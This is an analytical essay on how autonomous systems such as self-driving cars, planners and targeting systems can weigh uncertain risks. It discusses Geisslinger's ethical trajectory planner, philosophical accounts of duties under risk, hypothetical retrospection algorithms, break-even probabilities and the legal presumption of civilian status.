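Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner, with its terms weighted equally, in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing driving software. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which did not include risk in what it minimised. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to the ethical planner's own car were similar to those under the selfish planner, but the risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower.

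Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey's weights and also tested planners that each used a single term. The table shows the total estimated harm, on the scale from 0 to 1, across all the simulated collisions. The figures for people in other vehicles are his totals for all other road users minus those for pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | People in the car | People in other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
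|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Largest harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Considering risk at all made the biggest difference. Even the selfish planner cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half compared with the standard one, because avoiding collisions to protect the car also protects the people it would have hit. The ethical planner more than halved their harm again. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, while the automated car's own harm rose by only 0.51, although Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm to the automated car.

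The results give little support to mixing the terms. Minimising total risk alone led to less total harm than the ethical planner and almost the same harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The largest-harm planner, which was supposed to protect the worst-off, did worse for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner, probably because it ignores how likely a collision is. Equality protected pedestrians and cyclists best but led to about a third more total harm than the ethical planner. Small differences in the table may be due to chance because the simulations produced few collisions.

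Adding a cap to the ethical planner reduced total harm much more than replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one. Harm fell from 15.21 without a cap to 12.00 with a cap of 1 in 100,000, and each group's share of the harm hardly changed. A stricter cap of one in a million raised the total again, to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulation, in which other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the automated car did. If the car slowed down for safety, a vehicle that would have braked in real life could hit it from behind.

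The fixed traffic also prevented any test of the responsibility term, because nobody else could react and avoiding a collision was always up to the automated car. Many of the scenarios were deliberately dangerous, and the winning programs in a 2023 competition based on such scenarios solved no more than half of them. The harm figures are therefore useful for comparing planners but do not predict injuries on real roads.

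The probabilities may be the weakest part of the test. They left out errors in detecting and locating other road users. The normal distribution for a vehicle's future position also extended beyond the edges of the road, so some of its probability fell in places the vehicle could not reach. Geisslinger notes that this leads the planner to underestimate collisions. Tolksdorf and colleagues, who later used the same prediction network, Wale-Net, report that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments. In the two-path case, an error like this could get path 1 past the cap.

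Assessing risk and responsibility more than doubled the time the planner needed to compute each path. Most of the extra time went to factual estimates of collisions and injuries, and about 0.1% went to calculating the ethical cost.

### Objections to combining principles

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence, where the planner was also published. According to a summary by Tolksdorf and colleagues, they object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

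The principles conflict in the simulations as well as in the two-path case. When Geisslinger compared the paths that total risk, equality and largest harm would each select, they mostly matched, but in some scenarios the car's planned positions two seconds ahead differed by more than 10 metres on average. In his dissertation, submitted in October 2023, he defends combining the principles because each one gives unacceptable answers in some cases, which the others can correct. He presents the planner as an improvement on existing software, not as a complete ethical theory.

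This is a reasonable defence, since people also weigh conflicting considerations. But a weighted sum always produces an answer, even when no one can justify the weights. Someone who thinks a large risk to one person is unfair may not accept that a slightly faster journey or a slightly lower average risk can make up for it. The cap fits this view better because, when some path meets the cap, the planner can trade risks only below it.

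The objection that the planner takes principles out of context is more serious, and the largest-harm term is an example. Rawls wanted principles for the basic institutions of a society, such as its constitution and economy. He asked people to choose them without knowing their own place in it, and he argued that in this special situation it makes sense to choose the principles whose worst outcome is least bad. A car choosing a path usually has at least rough probabilities, but the largest-harm term does not use them. The person who would suffer the worst injury may also be the least likely to be hurt, so "worst-off" no longer has its ordinary meaning.

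A designer who wants to protect the worst-off could instead minimise the highest risk to any person. In the two-path case, this rule would favour path 2, where the highest risk is 0.007, compared with 0.010 on path 1. If the cyclist's probability on path 1 fell to 0.01, the rule would favour path 1, where the highest risk would then be 0.005. The largest-harm term would still favour path 2, because the possible injury would not change.

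### Risk as other road users see it

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the planner assesses everyone's risk from the automated car's point of view. They argue that it therefore neglects that a collision may hurt one party more than the other, and that one party may be less able to predict what the other will do. The first criticism seems mistaken, because the injury formula already assigns far more harm to a pedestrian than to the people in the car. The second is correct, because the planner accounts for the car's uncertainty about others but not theirs about the car.

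Their own planner estimates both. For each other vehicle, it computes a risk based on the car's uncertainty about that vehicle and another based on that vehicle's uncertainty about the car. It then minimises one of three costs, together with the car's deviation from its intended route and speed:

- egoistic cost: the average risk from the car's side
- altruistic cost: the average risk from the other vehicles' side
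- collective cost: half the egoistic cost plus half the altruistic cost

The averages run over all other vehicles, and the planner adds them up over its planning horizon, with an optional discount for later moments.

The choice of cost function can change how the car drives. At one simulated junction, the egoistic planner turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the collective planner let it pass first. In a merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other vehicles had little uncertainty about its movements, but slowed down and merged behind them when they had more.

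Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the three costs in 683 CommonRoad scenarios. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how much uncertainty there was about the others. The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently lowering the risk to others much further than the collective planner.

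The lower risk to others is expected, because the collective planner minimises that risk and the egoistic one ignores it. The small increase in the car's own risk is a more useful finding. However, the percentages describe the planner's risk estimates, not injuries or collisions, and they largely reflect T-junctions, which made up 547 of the 683 scenarios.

It is also unclear how far other road users' uncertainty should count as risk to them. Two vehicles that might collide face the same collision, and observers who knew all the facts would agree on how likely it was. In real traffic, uncertainty can make a collision more likely, because a surprised driver may brake or swerve into danger. The other vehicles in these simulations followed fixed paths, so uncertainty could not have this effect. Reducing their risk cost could therefore partly mean driving in a way that a real driver would find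 less alarming, which has some value but is not the same as preventing injury.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set other drivers' uncertainty about the car's position by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. They multiplied the spread of the car's predicted positions by a low, moderate or high factor, using the same factor for every other vehicle in a scene. On a real road, a single factor would not distinguish a driver behind the car from one who has it in a blind spot, so the car might accelerate into a narrow gap in front of someone who had not seen it.

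## Duties, rights and regret under risk

The planners described so far mostly treat an injury as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Many moral theories also contain duties that no benefit can outweigh. Absolutists, for example, hold that it is wrong to kill an innocent person however much good the killing would do. But a machine rarely knows that an act will kill, and the duty does not cover an act with a 1% chance of killing someone.

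### How likely is too likely?

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways an absolutist could apply the duty not to kill innocent people to risky acts. The first is to forbid every act that has any chance of killing an innocent person, but this would rule out driving. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to kill, but this would make the duty useless because hardly anything is certain. The third is to forbid acts whose probability of killing is above some threshold, however good their consequences, and to allow acts below it if their consequences are good enough.

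Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against the probability threshold. Their example, as Huemer reports it, is the killing of a skier who threatens several people's lives, when nobody knows whether he intends to. An absolutist who thinks the skier's intent matters must say how probable his innocence has to be before killing him is absolutely forbidden.

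Suppose the limit is 5%, and an agent can perform two acts that would each have very good consequences but also carry an independent 4% chance of killing an innocent person. The limit allows each act on its own. But performing both has a 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, so the limit forbids the pair.

This conflicts with a plausible principle. If it is fine to do A whether or not you do B, and fine to do B whether or not you do A, it should be fine to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases where each act is fine only if you don't do the other. For example, a bomb may be safe if you cut only the red wire or only the blue wire but explode if you cut both, because cutting one wire changes what cutting the other will do. The two 4% acts do not affect each other, so the principle applies to them.

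### Replies to the two-act problem

One reply is that the limit applies to sequences of acts, so an agent who has taken one 4% risk may not take the second. Huemer tests this reply on criminal courts, assuming an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. If courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of the limit, a million convictions would still punish about 50 innocent people, and the chance of punishing at least one is practically 100%. The reply also leaves unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If every jury's verdicts count, the standard of proof has to rise with each new trial, but if only a juror's own verdicts count, two jurors in the same trial may need different standards.

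Another reply applies the limit to each person. No act may give any individual more than a set chance of having their rights violated, but the total risk across many people may be higher. This permits courts to operate, since each innocent defendant faces only a small risk. But Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war in either of two ways, both of which would save far more lives than are lost. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing the million civilians inside. A limit of 10% per person forbids the shooting but permits destroying the city, because each civilian has only a 10% chance of being in the city picked. A limit per person therefore also needs some check on the total risk.

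The doctrine of double effect offers a third solution. It forbids harming the innocent intentionally but can allow harm foreseen as a side effect. Agents usually know their own intentions better than they know the future, so an absolute ban on intending harm seems easier to obey. A self-driving car never aims at a pedestrian, so the ban would not restrict the car's ordinary risks. An armed drone does aim at someone, so applying the ban to it once again requires estimating how likely the target is to be a civilian.

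Thresholds also look arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney imagines someone with tickets to a game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. There is no obvious reason why going to the game should be fine at a 27% chance of having promised and strictly forbidden at 28%. Tarsney derives a threshold from the principle of stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. He treats keeping a promise as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad, with a pleasant afternoon in between. Painting dominates the game only if the chance of a promise is at least 50%. Below that, the game is more likely than painting to turn out at least as well as a pleasant afternoon.

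That justifies the threshold, but a car that used it alone could keep driving despite a 40% chance that the object ahead is a person. Dominance only rules options out, so a designer can add a stricter rule. Tarsney also answers the two-act problem, though he calls his answer intuitively imperfect. Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) instead proposes discarding the acts whose expected "duty value" is too low, then choosing the act with the highest expected value from the rest.

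Huemer proposes giving every duty a finite weight. If an act that is certain to kill someone has a weight of W against it, an act with a 4% chance of killing someone has 0.04W against it. Two such acts have a total of 0.08W against them, whether the agent considers them separately or together. Even if W is enormous, some benefit would be large enough to justify killing an innocent person, and an absolutist will say that the duty no longer exists. This drawback seems worth accepting for a machine that must constantly act on probabilities, since the absolute versions give it either no guidance or instructions it cannot follow.

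### A million journeys

A manufacturer faces the two-act problem on a much larger scale. Suppose that each journey by one of its cars has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously hurting somebody, and that the fleet makes a million journeys. If the journeys are independent, the chance of at least one such injury is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

and the expected number of injuries is one. To keep the chance of any injury below 5%, each journey could carry a risk of only about one in 20 million. If the company then doubled its fleet, it would have to halve the risk per journey again, although nothing about any single journey had changed. This is the problem of the juries whose standard of proof rises as other juries convict.

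The cars run the same software, so the manufacturer makes a single decision about how cautious they will be on every journey. For a large enough fleet, that decision is practically certain to hurt someone. A duty never to adopt a policy that will injure people would therefore rule out such a fleet, along with ordinary buses. Even without that duty, one can still ask the manufacturer how many people its policy will hurt, who they are, and what justifies exposing them to that risk.

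The last two questions cannot be answered from the risk per journey alone. If the million journeys each endanger a different person, each person bears a one-in-a-million risk. Someone who meets ten of these cars a day while crossing a busy road, at the same risk each time, has about a 0.36% chance of serious injury in a year. The risk per manoeuvre is the same in both cases, so a cap on it would not distinguish them.

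### Justifying a risk to the person exposed

Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, starts from the ordinary moral view that I may not damage your health or property just because someone else would gain more than you lose. He extends this view to risk, arguing that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to a risk of harm through the actions of others. "Prima facie" here means that good reasons can override the right.

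Other considerations often have to override a person's right not to be exposed to risk. For example, a driver endangers pedestrians, and smoke from a chimney adds to the neighbours' risk of lung disease. Risk analysts usually defend such risks by saying that they are very small or that the total benefits exceed them. Hansson objects that both defences leave out who bears the risk and who benefits. He also rejects a test from negligence law, under which a risk is acceptable if an average person would accept it when bearing all the costs and receiving all the benefits. Some people are more cautious than average, and we are not entitled to impose a risk on them just because most of us would accept it.

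His alternative is to justify risks as part of an exchange. I let others drive near me and in return I may drive near them, and people can trade different kinds of risk in the same way. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. It is not enough for total benefits to exceed total harms, because the justification has to be one that could be offered to the person exposed.

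A pedestrian who never rides in a self-driving car may still gain if the cars replace more dangerous drivers. But suppose the cars are safer for most people and worse at detecting people in wheelchairs. The average risk falls, but the risk to wheelchair users is not justified unless the designers correct the fault or wheelchair users gain enough in some other way. Hansson's test therefore requires separate risk estimates for different groups, and the fleet's operator has to know which groups the software handles badly.

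Philosophers have not agreed on what a right against risk involves. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, says that attempts to spell it out meet a series of notorious puzzles. He proposes to solve them by distinguishing two ways of thinking about risk, one of which is not simply a matter of probability. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, argues that killing an innocent person is worse the riskier the act was, because a riskier killing shows more disrespect for the victim and does more to undermine their security. If that is right, two otherwise identical fatal collisions can differ morally because one car had estimated a 2% chance of a person ahead and the other 40%.

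### Looking back before acting

Hansson noticed that companies rarely defend a serious accident as an acceptable result of a policy that was beneficial overall. They say they should have done more, or they blame someone else. He concludes that reasoning by expected utility is unstable, because people abandon it when a disaster they had accounted for happens. Public embarrassment could explain some of this, and people may abandon a sound policy for bad reasons. Still, a choice that its makers could not defend to a victim's family should be reconsidered before it is made.

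In Sven Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, a decision-maker imagines ways each option could turn out and judges the choice from that later moment. The judgement uses the decision-maker's present moral values and only the information available when the choice was made. The decision-maker looks especially for the outcomes in which each option would be hardest to defend. If some options are acceptable from every such viewpoint, the decision-maker should choose one of them. Otherwise, the decision-maker should choose the option that is least unacceptable when judged from its worst viewpoint.

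This differs from avoiding regret. A factory owner installs a fire alarm in a temporary building, and no fire ever breaks out. The money was still well spent, because there might have been a fire. If a fire had broken out, the owner might have wished he had bought a far more expensive sprinkler system and still defended his choice, because a fire was unlikely and the sprinklers would have prevented other investments.

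The same reasoning applies to the night-time car. If it brakes for a bin bag and a passenger in the car behind is injured, its designers can reply that the expected harm of driving on was more than twice that of braking. They have no comparable reply if the car drives on despite a 2% chance that the object is a person, and hits someone.

Hansson anticipates the objection that judging a decision from an imagined future adds nothing, since the judgment still uses present values and information. He answers that people take an accident more seriously when they imagine it. That is plausible for a risk manager, but representing an accident does not make software take it more seriously, so a machine version of the method needs some other advantage.

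### The machine version

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* turns the method into an algorithm.

1. For every outcome that each act could have, the software forms an argument: from this starting point, the act was acceptable, and it led to this outcome with this probability.
2. It compares each argument with the arguments for other acts and asks two questions about every moral principle. Did this outcome violate the principle when the other outcome did not? And did this act have a greater probability of violating it than the other act? If both answers are yes, the other argument defeats this one.
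3. It adds up the probabilities of each act's undefeated outcomes and selects the act with the highest total.

The second question prevents judgement by hindsight, because a bad outcome does not count against an act that was the better choice given what was known at the time. Under a utilitarian principle, the first question compares the utility of the two outcomes, and the second compares the expected utility of the two acts.

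The paper's example is a university library system. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system has loan records showing that everyone else on the course borrowed the same book. Recommending it would misuse the other students' data. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it. Recommending it therefore gives a 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% chance of a pass, compared with 30% if the system makes no recommendation. If passing is all that matters, the system recommends the book.

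If the system also has a rule of equal standing against misusing data, recommending breaks that rule in every outcome, so every argument for recommending is defeated. Staying silent can be criticized only if the student fails, so arguments for silence with a total probability of 0.3 remain undefeated, and the system stays silent.

With several principles, the algorithm shows which of them an act would violate and in which outcomes. Its designers see this as useful for explaining decisions, which is a better argument in the case of a machine than Hansson's appeal to imagination. But with only one utilitarian principle and a single scale of utility, the procedure always selects the act with the highest expected utility. That act never loses on the second question, and any act with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome that loses on both. The method can therefore differ from the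 standard expected-utility calculation only when its designers include something beyond that principle and scale.

The algorithm also departs from Hansson when every act is open to criticism. Hansson considers how indefensible an act would be at its worst, given the probabilities known beforehand. The algorithm instead uses the probability that the act will be open to criticism, so a slight objection counts as much as a serious one.

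### The lost insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the method from single acts to multi-step plans. Its test case comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may die before the next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it.

In the simple version, the delivery is two hours away. If Hal waits, he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour, so a 16% chance (0.4²) of surviving both. If he takes Carla's insulin, there are four possible outcomes.

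| Outcome of taking the insulin | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Both die | 0.1 | −20 |

With each death at −10, the expected utilities are

- taking: 0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5
- waiting: 0.16 × 0 + 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4

Taking the insulin lowers Hal's risk of death from 84% to 25% and raises Carla's from zero to 25%. A utilitarian would take it, but someone with an absolute rule against theft would wait. The planner lets stakeholders rank such theories. A higher-ranked theory overrides those below it, and the planner uses the retrospective arguments to decide between theories of equal rank.

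The researchers ran the planner on a longer version in which the delivery is 200 minutes away and each step lasts ten minutes. Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each step without insulin and a 20% chance of being caught and forced to wait. Carla has a 10% chance of dying in each step without hers. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. The last column of the table gives the plan's "non-acceptability", which is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes, with each outcome counted once for every argument that defeats it.

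| Theories and their ranking | Planner's choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal first | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Carla first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft, all equal | Take the insulin | 0.237 |
| Ban on theft only without compensation | Take it and leave the larger payment | 0.147 |

(For the last run, the paper's table lists Carla's welfare in second place, but the result fits an equal ranking better.)

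The ban on theft has little effect. It adds 0.128 to the non-acceptability. This number is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, apparently the chance that Hal avoids being caught and survives two steps. In most outcomes he dies or is stopped before he can steal anything, so he never breaks the rule. The larger payment has a 70% chance of covering the cost of the insulin, which reduces the amount added to 30% of 0.128.

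The researchers say that taking the insulin matches intuition when Hal and Carla rank equally, because Hal's life is at greater risk. The choice is closer than that suggests, since by the planner's figures taking the insulin raises Hal's expected utility by 1.28 and lowers Carla's by 1.10. Because a death is valued at −10, Hal's chance of survival rises by about 13 percentage points and Carla's falls by 11.

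The planner counts how often someone could object and ignores how much each person stands to lose, so it would take the insulin even if Carla lost more than Hal gained. Suppose Hal is certain to die if he waits, and taking the insulin gives him a 10% chance of living but has a 20% chance of killing Carla. The expected number of deaths is 1 if he waits and 1.1 if he takes it. The planner still chooses to take it, because waiting is open to objection on Hal's behalf in every outcome, while taking it is open to objection on Carla's behalf in only 20% of cases.

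Ranking one theory first brings back the problem that absolutists had with small risks. If Carla comes first, Hal has to wait at home even if taking her insulin would certainly save him and expose her to a one-in-a-million risk. If Hal comes first, the slightest improvement in his chances justifies any risk to her. Neither ranking is reasonable when their lives matter equally.

### A task under a moral constraint

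In 2021, Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein took a different approach, which they called ethically compliant sequential decision making. As *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* describes it, the machine is rewarded for an ordinary task, such as delivering parcels quickly, and constrained by a moral principle. The planner finds the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the principle.

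For example, suppose that a delivery robot may not accept more than a 2-in-100,000 chance of knocking someone over.

| Route | Time | Chance of knocking someone over |
|---|---|---|
| Through the market | 10 minutes | 3 in 100,000 |
| Along the high street | 14 minutes | 1 in 100,000 |
| Around the park | 20 minutes | 0.2 in 100,000 |

The robot takes the high street rather than the safer route around the park because the planner chooses the fastest route that meets the constraint. Like a cap on risk, the constraint rules out taking a large risk for a small gain in speed. But if the limit were 0.1 in 100,000, no route would qualify and the planner would return nothing. This would be a more serious problem for a car already travelling at 30 mph, which needs some instruction, than for a parcel delivery that can wait.

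The insulin planner always returns the least objectionable plan. Its version for machines with ordinary tasks reverses the order of priority by considering cost first. It discards every plan whose expected cost exceeds a budget set by the designers, then picks the least objectionable of the rest, using cost to break ties. The budget prevents an investment system, for instance, from giving its owner's money to charity until the business is bankrupt. But a machine with a tight budget will also discard a safe plan that is too slow, before comparing it with the others on moral grounds. Machines that can injure people should apply a limit on risk before a limit on cost, and keep a least-bad plan in reserve.

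### Probabilities supplied from outside

None of these methods can detect a wrong probability. An action whose risk is underestimated can satisfy a moral constraint or a planner's cap. In the simple insulin case, taking the insulin is better because Hal has a 40% chance of surviving each hour without it. If the true figure were 75%, he would have a 56% chance of surviving until the delivery, and waiting would score about −4.4, better than the −5 for taking it. The planner, still using 40%, would recommend taking the insulin, with a complete set of supporting arguments.

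Hansson's argument allows for doubt about the probabilities themselves. If drug A has a 70% chance of curing a patient and drug B an 80% chance, and both figures are well founded, a doctor probably has to prescribe B. If the figures are shaky, she has more freedom to choose. The algorithms, by contrast, treat a guessed probability exactly like a measured frequency.

The library system accepts words in place of exact probabilities, using a scale by the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent on which "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5. Suppose the system has no rule about data, but the other students' finding out counts five times as heavily as a pass. Recommending the book then has the higher expected utility if the chance of their finding out is below 4.8%, and staying silent does if the chance is higher. "Almost certainly not" covers 2% to 12%, so the phrase does not determine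 which act is right.

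## How sure a system must be before it acts

The library system should stop recommending the book once the chance of discovery passes 4.8%, its break-even probability. The night-time car's break-even probability is below 2%.

### Where the tipping point lies

Let p be the probability that the object in front of the night-time car is a person. Driving on causes 0.6 serious injuries on average if it is a person, and braking hard causes 0.005 whatever it is. The car should therefore brake when

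p × 0.6 > 0.005, or p > 0.005 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83%

If the car braked whenever an object had exactly a 0.83% chance of being a person, it would brake for 119 harmless objects for every person, and its braking would injure as many people as it saved.

The required probability depends only on the ratio between the harms. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) makes a similar calculation for a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, which is an 80% chance of holding. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a dunking is bad, the skater should try it, because any probability above 50% is enough. If the dunking were ten times as bad, the skater would need to be more than about 91% sure (10/11), so 80% would be too low.

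The car's break-even probability moves whenever either harm changes.

| Situation | Harm of driving on, if it is a person | Harm of braking | Break-even probability | Best action at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.83% | Brake |
| Almost nobody behind | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 0.08% | Brake |
| Lorry close behind | 0.6 | 0.02 | 3.3% | Drive on |
| Pedestrian's injury counts double | 1.2 | 0.005 | 0.42% | Brake |
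| Injuries behind count triple | 0.6 | 0.015 | 2.5% | Drive on |

The weights in the last two rows are moral judgments, while the presence of traffic behind the car is a fact. One designer might give the pedestrian's injury double weight because people in vehicles brought the danger onto the road. Another might give triple weight to injuries in the traffic behind because the car would be causing them to avoid hitting what is probably a bin bag.

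A detection threshold involves the same kind of judgment, even if nobody made it deliberately. Suppose a detector reports a person only when its confidence is above 50%. If hitting someone has a harm of 0.6, that threshold is right for braking only if braking causes 0.3 serious injuries on average, sixty times the figure assumed here. The engineers may have chosen 50% because it gave the fewest errors on test images, but that count gives missing a person the same weight as a false alarm.

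### Can the expert just report the probability?

Philosophers of science argued over a similar question in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) assumes that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

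Jeffrey replied that scientists should state the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the choice of what to do to the people who use those probabilities. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch for both uses will therefore apply the wrong standard to one of them. Using the stricter standard for both doesn't help, because it is too strict for the monkey.

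Jeffrey's advice suits the parts of a machine that estimate facts. A car can ease off the accelerator as well as brake hard, and the two actions have different break-even probabilities. Suppose easing off causes 0.0001 serious injuries and prevents 0.2 if the object is a person. Easing off is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the object is a person exceeds 0.05%. The planner can apply the right standard to each action only if the detector passes on low probabilities, such as 2%, instead of dropping everything below 50%. Passing them on also leaves all the moral weights in the planner, where a regulator can find them.

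The advice works less well for the machine as a whole. Jeffrey's scientist can report a probability without acting on it, but a moving car has to do something, and driving on is also a choice. In practice, its designers make the value judgment when they decide how much weight to give each harm. Jeffrey does allow a scientist to make a separate decision for each use of a hypothesis, which is closer to what a car does when it recalculates the break-even probability to account for the traffic behind it.

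Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and so has decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered Rudner's argument one of the strongest objections to his view.

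Rudner's argument applies to machines. Engineers have to decide when they have enough evidence of a classifier's calibration to let a planner rely on it, and they should require more evidence if the planner drives a car than if it sorts parcels. They could give the planner a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 4%, instead of a single figure. But they still have to stop testing at some point and release the car, and how soon they may do so depends on how much harm a mistake would cause.

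### In doubt, a civilian

Under the law of armed conflict, a person counts as a civilian if their status is in doubt. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets this rule, and *Civilian person*, an entry in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, repeats it. The entry defines civilians in a war between states as people who neither belong to the armed forces nor take part in a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous uprising against an invader. In a civil war, members of organised armed groups are not civilians either.

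A targeting system that follows this rule needs positive evidence that someone is a lawful target, not just a lack of evidence that the person is a civilian. The system also may not pick the more likely of "fighter" and "civilian", since it would then treat someone as a fighter on a 51% probability. Positive evidence can be hard to get, because a camera cannot show whether someone belongs to an armed group, and a man with a rifle may be a farmer. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection only while they do so. The system would therefore also have to detect when someone had stopped taking part.

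A classifier's accuracy can make its identifications seem more certain than they are. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people, of whom 10 are fighters. Its classifier recognises 90% of fighters and mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters. It will flag 9 fighters and about 50 civilians, so a flagged person has roughly a 15% chance of being a fighter.

Article 50 does not give a probability at which doubt begins. If the slightest doubt counted, an army could hardly ever attack anyone. Huemer raised the same difficulty for a ban on all risk of killing the innocent. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood the rule to apply only where substantial doubt remained after the available information had been assessed. It added that the rule did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but in 2023 its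 Defense Department revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

The presumption of civilian status differs from an expected-harm calculation, even if its threshold is uncertain. The calculation might recommend firing at someone who has a 40% chance of being a civilian and a 60% chance of being a general about to order a massacre. On an ordinary reading of Article 50, an attacker may not aim at him while that doubt remains, however valuable the target would be.

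In 2007 the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building such rules into an "ethical governor", a component between a robot's decision software and its weapon. The governor would block lethal force by default and permit an attack only if the robot's orders required it and the law of war did not prohibit it. Arkin argued that a robot could hold its fire when a target's status was uncertain because, unlike a soldier, it had no need to protect itself. This is a real advantage, though a smaller one when the robot is defending soldiers. But the governor depends on other software to describe the target. If that software wrongly puts the probability that a farmer is a fighter at 99%, the presumption will not apply.

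Official policy has relied more on human judgment. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross had gone further in 2021, urging governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

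### What another look is worth

An autonomous system that is uncertain about a hazard often has better options than acting at once or ignoring it, such as slowing down, gathering more information, asking a person or stopping. Decision theorists measure the benefit of gathering information by how much it improves the expected result of the choice that follows.

At a 2% chance that the object is a person, the night-time car's best immediate option is to brake, with an expected harm of 0.005. If the car could first identify the object with certainty, it would brake only for people, and the expected harm would fall to 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001. Perfect information would therefore prevent an expected 0.0049 serious injuries per encounter, which is the most any sensor could achieve.

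Suppose the car has a heat sensor that gives an alarm for 90% of people and 5% of other objects.

- The chance of an alarm is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067. After an alarm, the probability of a person is 0.018 / 0.067, or 27%, so the car brakes.
- The chance of no alarm is 0.933. The probability of a person is then 0.002 / 0.933, or about 0.2%, which is below the break-even probability, so the car drives on.
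- The expected harm is 0.067 × 0.005 + 0.002 × 0.6, or about 0.0015.

The reading prevents about 0.0035 serious injuries per encounter, even though the car now drives into one person in ten. Without the reading, the car would brake for everyone but injure more people behind it.

If a worse sensor detected only half of all people, with the same rate of false alarms, the probability that a person was there after no alarm would still be 1.06%. The car would brake with or without an alarm, so the sensor's reading would have no value for this decision.

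Waiting for more evidence can also cause harm. Suppose waiting for the heat sensor makes the car brake so late that a person ahead still has a 20% chance of serious injury. A real person sets off the alarm in 1.8% of encounters, so the delay adds 0.018 × 0.2 = 0.0036 to the expected harm, slightly more than the reading prevents. The car would do better to slow gently while it takes the reading. If slowing gently adds 0.0005 to the expected harm and leaves enough room to brake in time, the total expected harm is less than half that of braking hard at once.

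| Plan | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.0120 |
| Brake hard at once | 0.0050 |
| Take a reading, with enough time to brake afterwards | 0.0015 |
| Take a reading, but brake too late to prevent all injuries | 0.0051 |
| Ease off and take a reading | 0.0020 |

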